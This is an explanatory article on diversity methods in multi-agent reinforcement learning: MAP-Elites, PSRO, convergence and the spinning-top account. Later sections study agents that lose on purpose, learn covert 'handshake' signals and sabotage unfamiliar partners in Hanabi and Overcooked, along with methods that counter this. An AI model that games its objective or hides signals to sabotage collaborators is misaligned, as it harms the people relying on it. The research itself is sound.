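With a diversity term, every policy has to trade task reward against being different, and the result depends on $\lambda$. Quality-diversity methods, which come from evolutionary computation, avoid this trade-off by comparing each solution only with others that behave similarly. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring solution found so far in each cell, called its elite. It creates new candidates by randomly changing existing elites, and keeps a candidate if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the cell's current elite. A strong strategy therefore cannot replace a weaker one in a different cell.

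This is harder in a competitive game, because both the score and the behaviour depend on the opponent. A cat chasing a slow mouse may look skilful, and its path will change if the mouse runs somewhere else. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME) therefore evolves one side at a time. It fixes a set of opponents, builds a separate archive of solutions against each, and selects some of the elites as fixed opponents for the other side. To describe behaviour, it draws each game as a single picture and uses an image-recognition network to turn the picture into a list of numbers.

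The archive also needs a rule for when two behaviours count as different. GAME uses a fixed number of cells but lets them move. When a new behaviour is further from every existing cell than the two closest cells are from each other, GAME gives it a cell and removes one of those two. Designers can therefore limit the archive's size without knowing in advance which behaviours will appear.

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, studied how GAME should choose its next set of opponents. The original version groups the elites by how their games look and takes the best from each group. Anne and colleagues instead make all the elites play a tournament against the previous opponents. For each elite, their "Ranking" method orders the opponents by how well the elite did against them. It then groups elites with similar rankings, even if their games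 look different, and takes the one with the highest average score from each group. A second method, "Pareto", favours elites that no other elite matches or beats across all the opponents.

Anne and colleagues tried these methods in three simple games, with small neural networks as players. They then played the final sets of players from all the methods against each other. In the cat-and-mouse game, a cat that scores above 0.5 has caught the mouse. The last column shows the score of the best cat in each set against the mouse that is hardest for that set.

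| How GAME chose opponents | Best left-side Pong player's win rate | Best cat's win rate | Best cat's score against the hardest mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 59.8% | 56.7% | 0.81 |
| Pareto | 59.9% | 52.6% | 0.60 |
| Appearance of the games | 53.8% | 42.0% | 0.47 |
| At random | 54.0% | 39.5% | 0.48 |

Choosing opponents that posed different difficulties helped a good deal, while choosing opponents whose games looked different was hardly better than choosing at random. With Ranking, for every mouse, the set of cats included one that could counter it. This supports Balduzzi and colleagues' view that differences in results matter more than differences in appearance. But the tournament takes extra games, and GAME does not reuse most of them.

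The advantage is less clear in Anne and colleagues' measure of coverage, which counts how many different patterns of strengths and weaknesses a set contains. Ranking scored higher than random selection for three of the six sides in the three games and lower for the other three. It seems to have mainly produced better players and better counters, without consistently increasing the number of distinct challenges.

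An archive may also contain no player that is safe to use alone. In Pong, even the most robust player in a typical set scored zero against at least one opponent, although for every opponent the set included some player that could at least draw. To benefit from that, someone would have to know the opponent before choosing a player.

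## Why variety can stay useful after learning levels off

Training against varied opponents takes extra games and extra training runs, and a diversity term also reduces task reward. In most training runs, win rates eventually level off and new opponents seem to add little. Whether a designer should then stop adding variety depends on what the variety was for and on what exactly has levelled off.

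### Paying for information and paying for variety

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for gathering information. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes a common version that adds $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to the reward for an action, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that situation and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns what the action does.

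Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A always gives 1 point and lever B always gives 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the agent pulls whichever lever currently has the higher sum of reward and bonus. It can choose B only while B's bonus is above 0.2, so it pulls B at most 25 times, however long training lasts. Those pulls lose at most 5 points in total compared with pulling A each time.

Suppose we drop the bonus and add a second agent, which gets an extra 0.3 points whenever it pulls a different lever from the first. The first agent always pulls A, so the second always pulls B, which gives it 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 points instead of 1. Over 10,000 pulls, the second agent gives up 2,000 points of task reward, and further learning won't change its choice. This could be worthwhile if lever A might break one day and someone wants an agent that is good at using B, but not if the only goal is task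 reward.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent soon learns how each move does against the others, and the exploration bonus fades. Variety is still needed, because any strategy other than an even mixture of the three moves can be exploited. A population of policies that each play only one move must therefore keep all three. It doesn't need a permanent diversity term, because the designer only has to keep the three policies once they exist.

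An exploration bonus can also persist after it stops being useful. Caron and colleagues point out that a bonus for surprising outcomes never fades where outcomes are random, so an agent may keep going back there with nothing left to learn. They prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment, and they warn that a persistent bonus can bias the final policy. On easy tasks, the bonus can do harm even earlier. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) report in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that agents rewarded for novelty get distracted on such tasks and do worse than agents trained on task reward alone.

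*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares two ways of encouraging variety in language models trained on maths problems. One rewards answers that the model has rarely given to a question so far in training. The other penalises repeated answers within the current batch. On unsolved questions, a batch of eight answers contained an average of 4.81 different ones with ordinary training, 4.86 with the reward for rare answers and 5.39 with the penalty for repetition. The reward led to more solved questions during training, while the penalty left more variety in the final model.

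Neither the reward for rarity nor the penalty is guaranteed to achieve the other's goal. Song and colleagues note that a model could earn the reward by giving the same rare answer throughout a batch, or avoid the penalty by giving the same set of different answers in every round. In their experiments, however, each method also helped somewhat with the other's goal.

### Three meanings of "converged"

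People can mean three things when they say that training has converged, and all three can be seen in the version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, that beats each of the others by 0.4.

| What has happened | Example | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One policy has stopped improving against its current opponents | paper, trained against rock | 1 |
| The population has solved its own meta-game | an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors | 0.4 |
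| The population has solved the full game | X | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper wins every game against opponents that always play rock, so it has nothing left to learn from them. Its learning curve is flat because it faces only those opponents, and it would lose every game to one that always plays scissors.

In the second case, no player can gain by switching to another policy in the population. This condition is easy to meet, because a solver can find an equilibrium of any payoff table, even one with a single policy. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a form of overfitting that can follow. The equilibrium reflects only the policies found so far, so a best response to it may add little, even when a best response to some other mixture would add much more.

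Variety can lower exploitability in both cases, but a diversity term isn't always necessary. Ordinary PSRO would find X in the next round without one. The term is useful when the best-response search is likely to miss something or the budget will run out first, as in the game with seven peaks, where ordinary PSRO got stuck.

In the third case exploitability is already zero, so it can't fall further. Suppose a population contains rock, paper and X but not scissors. The meta-game solution is X, so the next policy trains against X. Another copy of X would tie and earn 0. Scissors loses 0.4 to X, but if the diversity term gives a score of 1 for a move the population lacks and $\lambda$ is 0.5, scissors earns 0.1 overall, so training produces it.

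The damage depends on what the designer deploys. If it is the population's least exploitable mixture, the designer has only wasted a training run, because the population still contains X and that mixture is as good as before. If it is the newest policy, it loses to rock every time. In this example a weight below 0.4 would have been harmless. Terms that reward randomness have no such harmless range, because any fixed weight above zero makes it worthwhile to play the losing moves at least occasionally.

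### Why the third meaning is hard to certify

Proving that a pair of policies is an equilibrium requires showing that neither player could gain by switching to any other policy. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, calculate that even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ deterministic strategies that behave differently. That number overstates the difficulty, since a computer can solve tic-tac-toe by searching its positions without listing strategies. Go and StarCraft have far too many positions to search exhaustively.

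The remaining test is to train an attacker. If it wins, the claim of equilibrium is false, but if it fails, the attacker may just have been poor. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a result that nobody has refuted with the resources available, which is about as much as anyone can claim for a large game. Even that status can be temporary, as attacks on finished Go programs have shown.

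A designer who sees a flat learning curve therefore usually knows that training has converged in the first sense and perhaps the second, but can't tell whether it has converged in the third. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for continuing to look for new kinds of opponent, but it never goes away, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

### When the diversity weight should fade

If the designer wants a spread of behaviours for its own sake, as with the backup lever, there is no reason to reduce $\lambda$, the weight on variety, even though some task reward is lost. If variety is only a means to a less exploitable agent, $\lambda$ should fall as new kinds of opponent stop revealing weaknesses.

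Exploration research offers some ways to adjust the weight on the bonus. Caron and colleagues let it fall over time. Chen and colleagues' method adjusts it automatically, lowering it when exploration is unnecessary and raising it when the task requires more. In a one-player task, the environment usually stays the same, so information about it stays valid. But in a game, an opponent that was once harmless may become dangerous after the agent changes, and a weight that falls on a fixed schedule could reach zero just before the bonus is needed.

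There is little guidance for populations, although Yao and colleagues mention earlier research that adapts a diversity weight during training. They also discuss a schedule that runs in the opposite direction, in which Liu, Jia and colleagues switched on their payoff-based diversity term only later in training. Yao and colleagues suspect this was because the term would otherwise have encouraged agents to lose on purpose to get unusual results.

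One sensible test would be to train two sets of attackers against the current agent for the same amount of compute, one with the diversity term and one without. If the first set no longer finds weaknesses that the second misses, the term is no longer worth using. The designer can also vary the weight of the diversity term between agents. An opponent that nobody will deploy can give up some task reward for an unusual strategy, while the agent meant for deployment trains only to win. ROA-Star did roughly this by rewarding its exploiters for following neglected human strategies, although it chose those strategies from a list instead of using a measure of difference.

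### Keeping old opponents is a separate decision

Three other arguments for variety are that it prevents agents from forgetting, guards against opponents who adapt after deployment, and provides tests for later versions. These arguments mostly support keeping existing opponents rather than creating new ones.

Agents can forget how to beat earlier opponents, but playing against past versions largely fixed this problem for AlphaStar. Researchers in co-evolution, where several populations evolve in competition with one another, had met the same problem earlier. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, a trait could look useless, disappear and then become useful again. Co-evolution researchers addressed this by keeping an archive of strategies. One such archive, the "Nash memory" of 2003, stores the strategies that make up an equilibrium among those found so far. These methods don't need to reward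 novelty, because an agent can only forget how to beat opponents it has already met.

Keeping an archive of opponents also takes computing time. In PSRO, every new policy has to play all the saved opponents, and Yao and colleagues report that filling in the payoff table took 31.3% of their computing time in Leduc poker, about four times as much as calculating their diversity term. Prioritised sampling reduces the computation for the learner, but the learner still has to play old opponents occasionally to check whether it still beats them.

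If the deployed policy is an equilibrium policy of a two-player zero-sum game, opponents gain nothing on average by adapting to it. If it isn't, they can look for its weaknesses, and variety in training helps only to the extent that it has already removed them. A mixture of policies gives extra protection only if the player draws a new policy for every game, because an opponent who faces the same policy ten times in a row can learn to beat it.

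The professionals who played ROA-Star over two sessions did better as they got to know it, even though it had trained in a varied league. Against opponents who learn in this way, a fixed archive from before deployment is a limited defence. Further training against new exploiters would help, perhaps starting from the games the agent has lost. Those exploiters need to find ways to win, and being different is useful only if it helps them do so.

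Old opponents are also useful as tests. A designer who changes the network or the training method can run the new version against the archive and quickly see whether it has lost an old defence. However, an agent that has trained against every member of the archive will probably pass this test even if it is weak against slightly different play. The designer should therefore keep some opponents out of training, as AlphaStar did with 17 held-out strategies, and replace them from time to time. Of the three arguments, only this one gives a lasting reason to create new opponents, although creating them doesn't require training the deployed agent with a diversity term.

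### The spinning-top account

The case for continued variety depends on there still being cycles to find. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the strategies of games people enjoy are arranged like a spinning top. In their picture, height is overall strength, and the width at each height is the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, and widest in the middle, where players have many styles that counter one another. It narrows again near equilibrium play, where there are fewer cycles left to find and results depend more on skill than on style.

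Their main theorem shows how wide the middle can be. The proof constructs strategies that use their moves to send messages:

1. Each strategy has a number and spells it out in its opening moves.
2. Each player reads the other's number from those moves.
3. Both players look up the two numbers in a shared table, which lists who should win, and then play so that this happens.

If each player can send $n$ bits before the result is settled, there are about $2^n$ strategies that differ in the message they send, and the table of results between them can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long cycle. In Go, each player can use half the board for messages. The order in which they fill 180 points can convey about 1,000 bits, and either side can still lose afterwards by resigning. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which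 is enough for any pattern among 47 strategies.

Nobody who wanted to win would play like this. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish the overall shape. They support the narrow upper part with a calculation for tic-tac-toe. Among players who search a certain number of moves ahead, the cycle length the theorem guarantees falls rapidly as the search gets deeper.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers created about 1,000 agents for each of eight board games by running standard search programs at different strengths and with different random seeds. Some of the agents tried to lose. The researchers then sorted the agents into "Nash clusters". The first cluster contains the strategies that an equilibrium uses. Removing these and finding an equilibrium of the remaining strategies gives the second cluster, and the process repeats until no agents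 remain. In the game with X, the first cluster is X alone and the second is rock, paper and scissors. A large cluster means that many strategies of similar strength are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

In all eight board games, and among about 900 agents from the AlphaStar league, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and smaller at both extremes. Some games designed for research were exceptions. In Colonel Blotto, clusters kept growing with strength, because a player has to mix over every reordering of the same allocation across battlefields. Kuhn poker showed a similar pattern. Even in Go on a 3×3 board, the strongest clusters were small but still contained more than one strategy.

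These results are limited evidence about large games. The board games were either tiny versions, such as Go on boards of up to 4×4, or relatively simple games, such as Connect Four. The strong agents all came from the same few search programs, and nobody trained an attacker to beat them, so the sample can miss the rare counter-strategies that matter for exploitability. The StarCraft sample may instead overrepresent counter-strategies, because the league trained later agents to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the shape of this sample describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

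### Evidence from human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using samples from over a billion online games. The size of the Nash clusters and the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700 and were lower above and below that range.

The result fits the spinning top, but the method could produce part of that shape by itself. The analysis treats each narrow range of ratings as one strategy, so it ignores differences in style among, for example, players rated around 1500. When two groups never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo ratings predict. Elo predictions can't contain cycles, so cycles may look rare at very high and very low ratings partly because few people play there. Sanjaya and colleagues found that cycles peak at the most common ratings and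 suggest that cycles keep players stuck there, but the missing games could also explain the pattern.

Chance results can also look like cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, examined 4.7 million games between strong online chess players. The main pattern in the results was fully transitive only when they limited the data to pairs who had met more than 80 times. In professional StarCraft, the main pattern remained less transitive than in chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. This supports a narrow top in chess and a wider one in StarCraft. The check is not entirely independent, since Czarnecki and Gidel also worked on the spinning-top paper. The data is also limited because people who play each other 80 times do not try every strange strategy the game allows.

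### How large a population has to be

In their spinning-top account, Czarnecki and colleagues start with an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Each strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed-size population and repeatedly replaces one member with a new policy that beats all the current members.

A new policy that beats every member of the population can't come from below the strongest layer the population has reached. It can come from the same layer, but not indefinitely if the population is big enough to hold that whole layer, so eventually the new policy must come from a higher one. If all its members are below the widest layer, the population needs to be as large as that layer, but once it has a member above the widest layer, it needs to be only as large as the strongest layer it occupies.

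The game with X has two layers. With room for one policy, training can go from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever finding X. With room for three, it must succeed. (Two different policies are in fact enough, because only X beats both rock and paper.)

Real games don't have such clean layers, but a similar result holds for Nash clusters. If the population includes every member of a cluster, any policy that beats the whole population belongs to a stronger cluster. So a population needs to cover the styles at its current level, and it can safely drop much weaker ones. If the clusters get smaller towards the top, the population can too. An agent that starts from human games or has a good search method may begin above the level where clusters are largest and never need a very large population. This fits the AlphaStar results, where human data added more strength than exploiters did.

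Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea with the agents from their nine games. Starting with the weakest agents, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest agent that beat the current members on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but those above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost every case. A single agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one. Sanjaya and colleagues ran the same procedure on their chess data and found that populations of 50 or more always converged.

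These numbers don't apply to a new game. Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without searching the entire game, and anyone who could search the entire game could solve it. The 50 for chess is a number of rating groups, so it doesn't indicate how many neural networks a chess league should contain.

The results also depend on finding a policy that beats the whole population, and they concern progress in overall strength, which is different from safety against a particular attack. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can find policies that beat their training opponents but are still highly exploitable, citing the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. Attackers that play Go badly have beaten very strong Go programs, which could not happen in a strictly layered game.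 A designer who shrinks the population near the top therefore still needs opponents from much further down.

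## How pressure to differ pulls agents off the task

If the diversity weight λ is too high, training can favour a policy that is poor at the task.

| Policy | Task reward | Diversity | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.65 | 1.1 |

B scores 0.4 lower than A on task reward and 0.8 higher on diversity, so their totals are equal when the diversity weight λ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Above that, training favours B, even though it has only a third of A's task reward. A better learning algorithm would not help, because B is the best policy under the combined objective.

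The safe range for λ also depends on which policies training can find. If a longer search found a policy with a task reward of 0.1 and a diversity of 2, it would outscore A at any λ above about 0.26. A designer who had tested λ = 0.4 when training had found only A and B would have seen no problem.

### Losing on purpose

The problem is worse when the diversity term depends on results. Suppose payoffs run from −1 to 1 and a population's only payoff vector is (0.5, 0.5), meaning it earns 0.5 on average against each of two opponents. The gamescape is then a single point, and a distance bonus rewards new policies for being far from it.

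| New policy's payoffs | Average payoff | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 2.12 | 4.5 |

One policy is useful because it does better against a particular opponent than anything in the population, but a policy that loses every game earns a diversity bonus about 15 times larger. Losing every game also earns three times the bonus of winning every game, because a population that already wins more than it loses has results closer to all wins than to all losses. The bonus favours losing more as the population gets stronger.

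The gap is even wider with the squared distance that Liu, Jia and colleagues use. If the two opponents are equally likely, losing everything gives a higher total than winning everything once λ exceeds 0.5.

Yao and colleagues warn about this deliberate losing, and Liu, Jia and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. Their method picks one opponent at a time and trains the policy to score either higher or lower against it, whichever moves its results further from the gamescape. In the example, this pushes a policy that starts at (0.6, 0.6) towards winning and one that starts at (0.4, 0.4) towards losing. They acknowledge that a bad starting point can steer a policy towards worse rewards, so they add the payoff term last. This helps only if earlier training has already produced a good policy.

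Distance from the policy hull ignores payoffs, so it neither rewards losing in itself nor discourages it. In a large game, most unusual ways of playing are bad.

*Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that diversity terms pull best responses away from maximising reward, which easily produces a population that favours diversity over performance. Exploitability then stays high until the population covers most of the possible policies, which is rarely feasible in a complex game.

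In one example, a human on a small grid has to reach a shelter before being caught by a monster that can move two squares at a time in a straight line. The human has two good escape routes and one poor one, but following any of them to the end leads to capture. The human can reach the shelter by starting on one good route and switching to the other, and so needs a better combination of existing policies rather than a fourth route.

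Conflux-PSRO starts with the policies with the highest probability in the meta-game equilibrium and picks a few that behave differently from one another. It trains a "routing policy" to choose between them at every decision, then compresses the result into a single new policy. Diversity only affects the choice among policies that have already proved strong, so no diversity bonus competes with task reward. Huang, Lian and colleagues report lower exploitability than with existing methods.

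The grid is a constructed example, and the criticism does not hold for every diversity weight. In Yao and colleagues' Leduc poker experiments, only the highest weight did more harm than good.

### Specialists, trade-offs and sabotage

An agent that plays strangely hasn't necessarily given up on the task. It helps to separate three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What training rewards | What differs from ordinary training |
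|---|---|---|
| Narrow specialisation | Winning | The opponents |
| Trading task reward for difference | Winning, plus a bonus for being different | The goal |
| Sabotage | Some form of doing badly | The goal |

AlphaStar's exploiters were specialists because they trained only to win. An attacker that falls over looks odd, but it is also a specialist because it wins that way.

Policy B in the opening example gives up task reward to be different. ROA-Star's targeted exploiters had a similar incentive, since they earned a bonus for following a neglected human strategy. Training such an agent would still favor higher task reward if the bonus didn't shrink as a result.

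A policy that loses every game to get away from the population's score of (0.5, 0.5) would not adopt even a free improvement, because scoring higher would bring it closer to the population. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-sabotage" for behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game because the training objective includes something else.

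A low average win rate is a poor test for sabotage because specialists often have one too. A more useful check is to remove the diversity term and continue training against the same opponents. A specialist should not change, while an agent that was sabotaging or trading wins for diversity usually will.

### Self-sabotage in cooperative games

Partners in a cooperative game share one reward, so an agent that lowers its partner's reward also lowers its own. Diversity methods for these games often train agents to do this.

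The usual method is adversarial diversity, which looks for teams that do well by themselves but badly when they swap partners. The score of a policy with a copy of itself is its self-play score, and its score with a separately trained partner is its cross-play score. A new policy $\pi$ should then maximise

$$J(\pi,\pi)-\lambda\,J(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $J$ is the shared reward and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is an existing policy.

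Measuring diversity this way makes sense because, as Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, if two partners can swap places without affecting the score, the differences between them probably don't matter. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the same pot.

Subtracting the cross-play score has an advantage in a small game where two players repeatedly choose left or right without seeing each other's choices. Many plans, all compatible with one another, lead to one rewarded outcome, S. Only one plan leads to another outcome, G, and it is incompatible with the rest. A method that rewarded different action probabilities typically found several plans for S and never found G. Subtracting the cross-play score at full weight reduces the value of a second S plan to zero, because that plan works just as well with the first S policy.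 The G plan keeps its full value, and the second policy consistently learned it over ten runs.

### Covert signals

But agents can satisfy the objective more easily with what Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. In their Overcooked example, one cook starts by putting a plate in an unusual place. A partner from the same team picks it up, and the two then cook normally. If nobody moves the plate, the first cook treats the partner as a stranger and stops cooperating.

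Suppose a full game is worth 20 points and the handshake lowers the score by half a point. An honest policy that works perfectly with the old policy scores 20 − 20λ under the objective. A policy that cooks the same way but sabotages strangers scores 19.5. Sabotage therefore scores higher at any λ above 0.025, even though the two teams don't really differ in strategy.

Sarkar and colleagues explain why sabotage is so easy to learn. A good team reaches only a small fraction of the possible situations in a game, and its self-play score doesn't measure how it would behave in the others. Sabotage in those situations therefore barely lowers the score.

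*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem in a card game where two players see each other's cards but not their own. The players give limited hints and try to stack the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three invalid plays end the game with a score of zero.

The researchers trained agents to score well with copies of themselves and, in a quarter of the training games, to score badly with a fixed partner. They did this for four partners and compared the results with those from their own method, ADVERSITY. They counted it as sabotage whenever an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The table gives the range across the four partners.

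| | Plain adversarial diversity | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 23.8–23.9 | 23.9–24.2 |
| Score with the fixed partner | 0–0.01 | 1.9–9.1 |
| Score with the same method's agents from other runs | 0.6–6.2 | 8.3–24.1 |
| Sabotages per game with the fixed partner | 1.1–2.4 | 0.05–0.10 |

The plain agents scored very well on both measures in their objective. They played almost perfectly with themselves and were completely incompatible with the fixed partner. But they had learned to recognise their own copies and ruin the game for everyone else, committing an average of about 1.6 sabotages per game with partners they had never trained against.

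The lowest sabotage count, 1.1, probably understates the problem, because the agent in that case mostly played cards it had no hints about. This is terrible play, but it isn't sabotage under the strict definition. ADVERSITY's count is about what ordinary mistakes and risky bets would produce.

### Hiding the partner's identity

If agents sabotage strangers because they can recognise them, one solution is to remove the clues that identify strangers. ADVERSITY does this by simulating a continuation of the game at every decision. With probability λ, the partner in this continuation is the fixed agent, points count negatively, and the method estimates the hidden cards as if that agent had been the partner from the start. Otherwise, the partner is a copy of the learner and points count normally. Since any history can lead to either kind of continuation, the agent can't use the history to decide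 when to sabotage.

The method trains seven levels of policy in sequence, each building on the previous level's interpretation of the hints. The probability λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero. The last levels therefore train only for a high score, but they inherit conventions that remain incompatible with the fixed partner's. This is one of the clearer cases of temporary pressure producing a lasting difference, but the method requires a lot of training and relies on hidden information that it can reinterpret.

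Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, works even when players can see everything. It adds "mixed-play", in which each game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment the game switches to ordinary self-play without telling the agents, and only the reward after the switch counts. An agent that finds the plate untouched may therefore be playing with a copy of itself, in which case sabotage would lower its reward.

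The researchers tested the weight of mixed-play in a game with two players on a line of five spaces. Both players must move at every step, and they score when they land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. A perfect score is 2. The researchers already had one policy that worked well with a hand-written partner that favours moving right, and they wanted a second to suit a partner that favours moving left.

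| Weight of mixed-play | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-favouring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second policy has the lowest cross-play score, so it would count as the most diverse. But it is also the worst partner in the table, both for itself and for the left-favouring player. Too much mixed-play can make the second policy copy the first, which happened in 24% of games at a weight of 1. CoMeDi therefore requires two difficult choices of weight instead of one.

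### Sabotage without a signal

Hiding a partner's identity doesn't prevent sabotage if the saboteur doesn't need to recognise anyone. Lauffer and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-move game in which one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a designer wants two different teams. A sensible solution is for one team to play A and C and the other B and E. Each team then scores 1, and either mixed pair scores 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, its team's score drops to 0.9, and its score with the other team's row player drops from 0 to −1. The two teams' objectives add up to 2 with C and 1.9 + λ with D, so D scores higher under adversarial diversity whenever λ is above 0.1. Lauffer and colleagues set λ to 0.25 in their experiments.

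D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so no player trying to score well would choose it. There is no handshake, and the players see nothing before they move, so neither ADVERSITY nor mixed-play can prevent the switch.

A second game shows how the objective can invent diversity where none exists.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E always gives both players 1, so the column player has no reason to choose anything else. Adversarial diversity instead finds one team that plays A and C and another that plays B and D. Each gives up a tenth of its score to become incompatible with the other.

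### Requiring a best response to someone

Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to limit which policies can count as diverse. An agent may pursue any added objective $O_i$, but only with a policy that is a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in\text{BR}(\pi'_{-i})\ \text{for some}\ \pi'_{-i}$$

BR is the set of best responses, and $\pi'_{-i}$ can be any policy for the other players, including one that nobody has trained. In the first game, this rules out D and leaves the sensible pair of teams. In the second, it rules out both C and D, so both column players choose E.

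The constraint still allows unfriendly agents. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Driving straight on is the best response to someone who swerves, so an agent under the constraint can still drive straight on to force the other to give way. In a zero-sum game, an attacker that minimises its victim's reward is already a best response to the victim, so the constraint doesn't affect it.

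It is hard to check directly whether some partner exists that would justify a given policy. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) avoids the check by giving each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score as high as possible with its manipulator. The manipulator has the adversarial objective, but can affect the result only by changing what its agent learns. Each round has four steps:

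1. Copies of the agents take one or more learning steps with their manipulators.
2. The algorithm pairs the updated copies with one another and measures the adversarial objective, such as high self-play and low cross-play scores.
3. It calculates how each manipulator's behaviour affected this result through the copies' learning, and adjusts the manipulator to improve it.
4. The real agents take one ordinary learning step with their manipulators.

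After training, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the agents. In the larger games, the agents also spend a small part of their training with the partners they will meet in step 2, so that those partners are not completely unfamiliar.

This extra training may matter more than it seems, because the constraint as stated still permits handshakes in games with several moves. For example, a partner might refuse to cook unless it sees a plate in the strange place, and always pick up the plate when it does. The agent's best response is to put the plate there. Its score with this partner never depends on what it would do if nobody moved the plate, so it could plan to sabotage the game in that case and still satisfy the constraint. Some training with the real partners discourages this directly, because the agent earns reward for cooperating with them.

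### What RPG found

Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG on small matrix games, several Overcooked kitchens, reduced versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, and STORM, a grid game in which players collect red and green coins. Two STORM players score when they meet and present the same colour.

In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, they compared three methods of training a diverse population.

| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
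|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

Videos of the first two populations show agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner can't finish a dish. This blocking makes their strategies look completely incompatible. RPG found no incompatible strategies, which Lauffer and colleagues attribute to the kitchen being too simple to have any.

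RPG seems able to find real differences, although that result alone could mean it was too weak to do so. In STORM, it trained one agent to collect red coins and the other to collect green. When the two met, they began with their own colours, then responded to the mismatch by picking up a matching coin for part of the reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play reward to zero. In a version of STORM with one square that penalises both players, CoMeDi's agents deliberately used it to hurt unfamiliar partners, while RPG's agents avoided it.

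RPG can also search for weaknesses in a finished agent. An ordinary attacker in a cooperative game learns only to refuse to cooperate, which reduces any victim's reward and so reveals no weakness specific to that victim. In the small kitchen, an RPG attacker cut a self-play agent's reward from 240 to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise, because the victim's strategy depended on everyone going clockwise. Many sensible partners might also walk anticlockwise, so the weakness is worth fixing.

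The next table gives the rewards of four trained agents in a version of STORM where players can't see each other's positions. Of the two rational attackers, one minimises the victim's reward and the other maximises regret, by looking for a way of playing that another agent handles well and the victim doesn't.

| Victim's training | Ordinary attacker | Rational attacker, lowest reward | Rational attacker, highest regret |
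|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Training against reward-minimising RPG adversaries | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Training against regret-maximising RPG adversaries | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The regret attacker shows that self-play is less robust than some other methods. The attacker that minimises reward didn't reveal this difference because it often failed to find weaknesses. Against the regret attacker, diversity added little protection here, even without sabotage. The two agents that trained directly against rational adversaries did much better.

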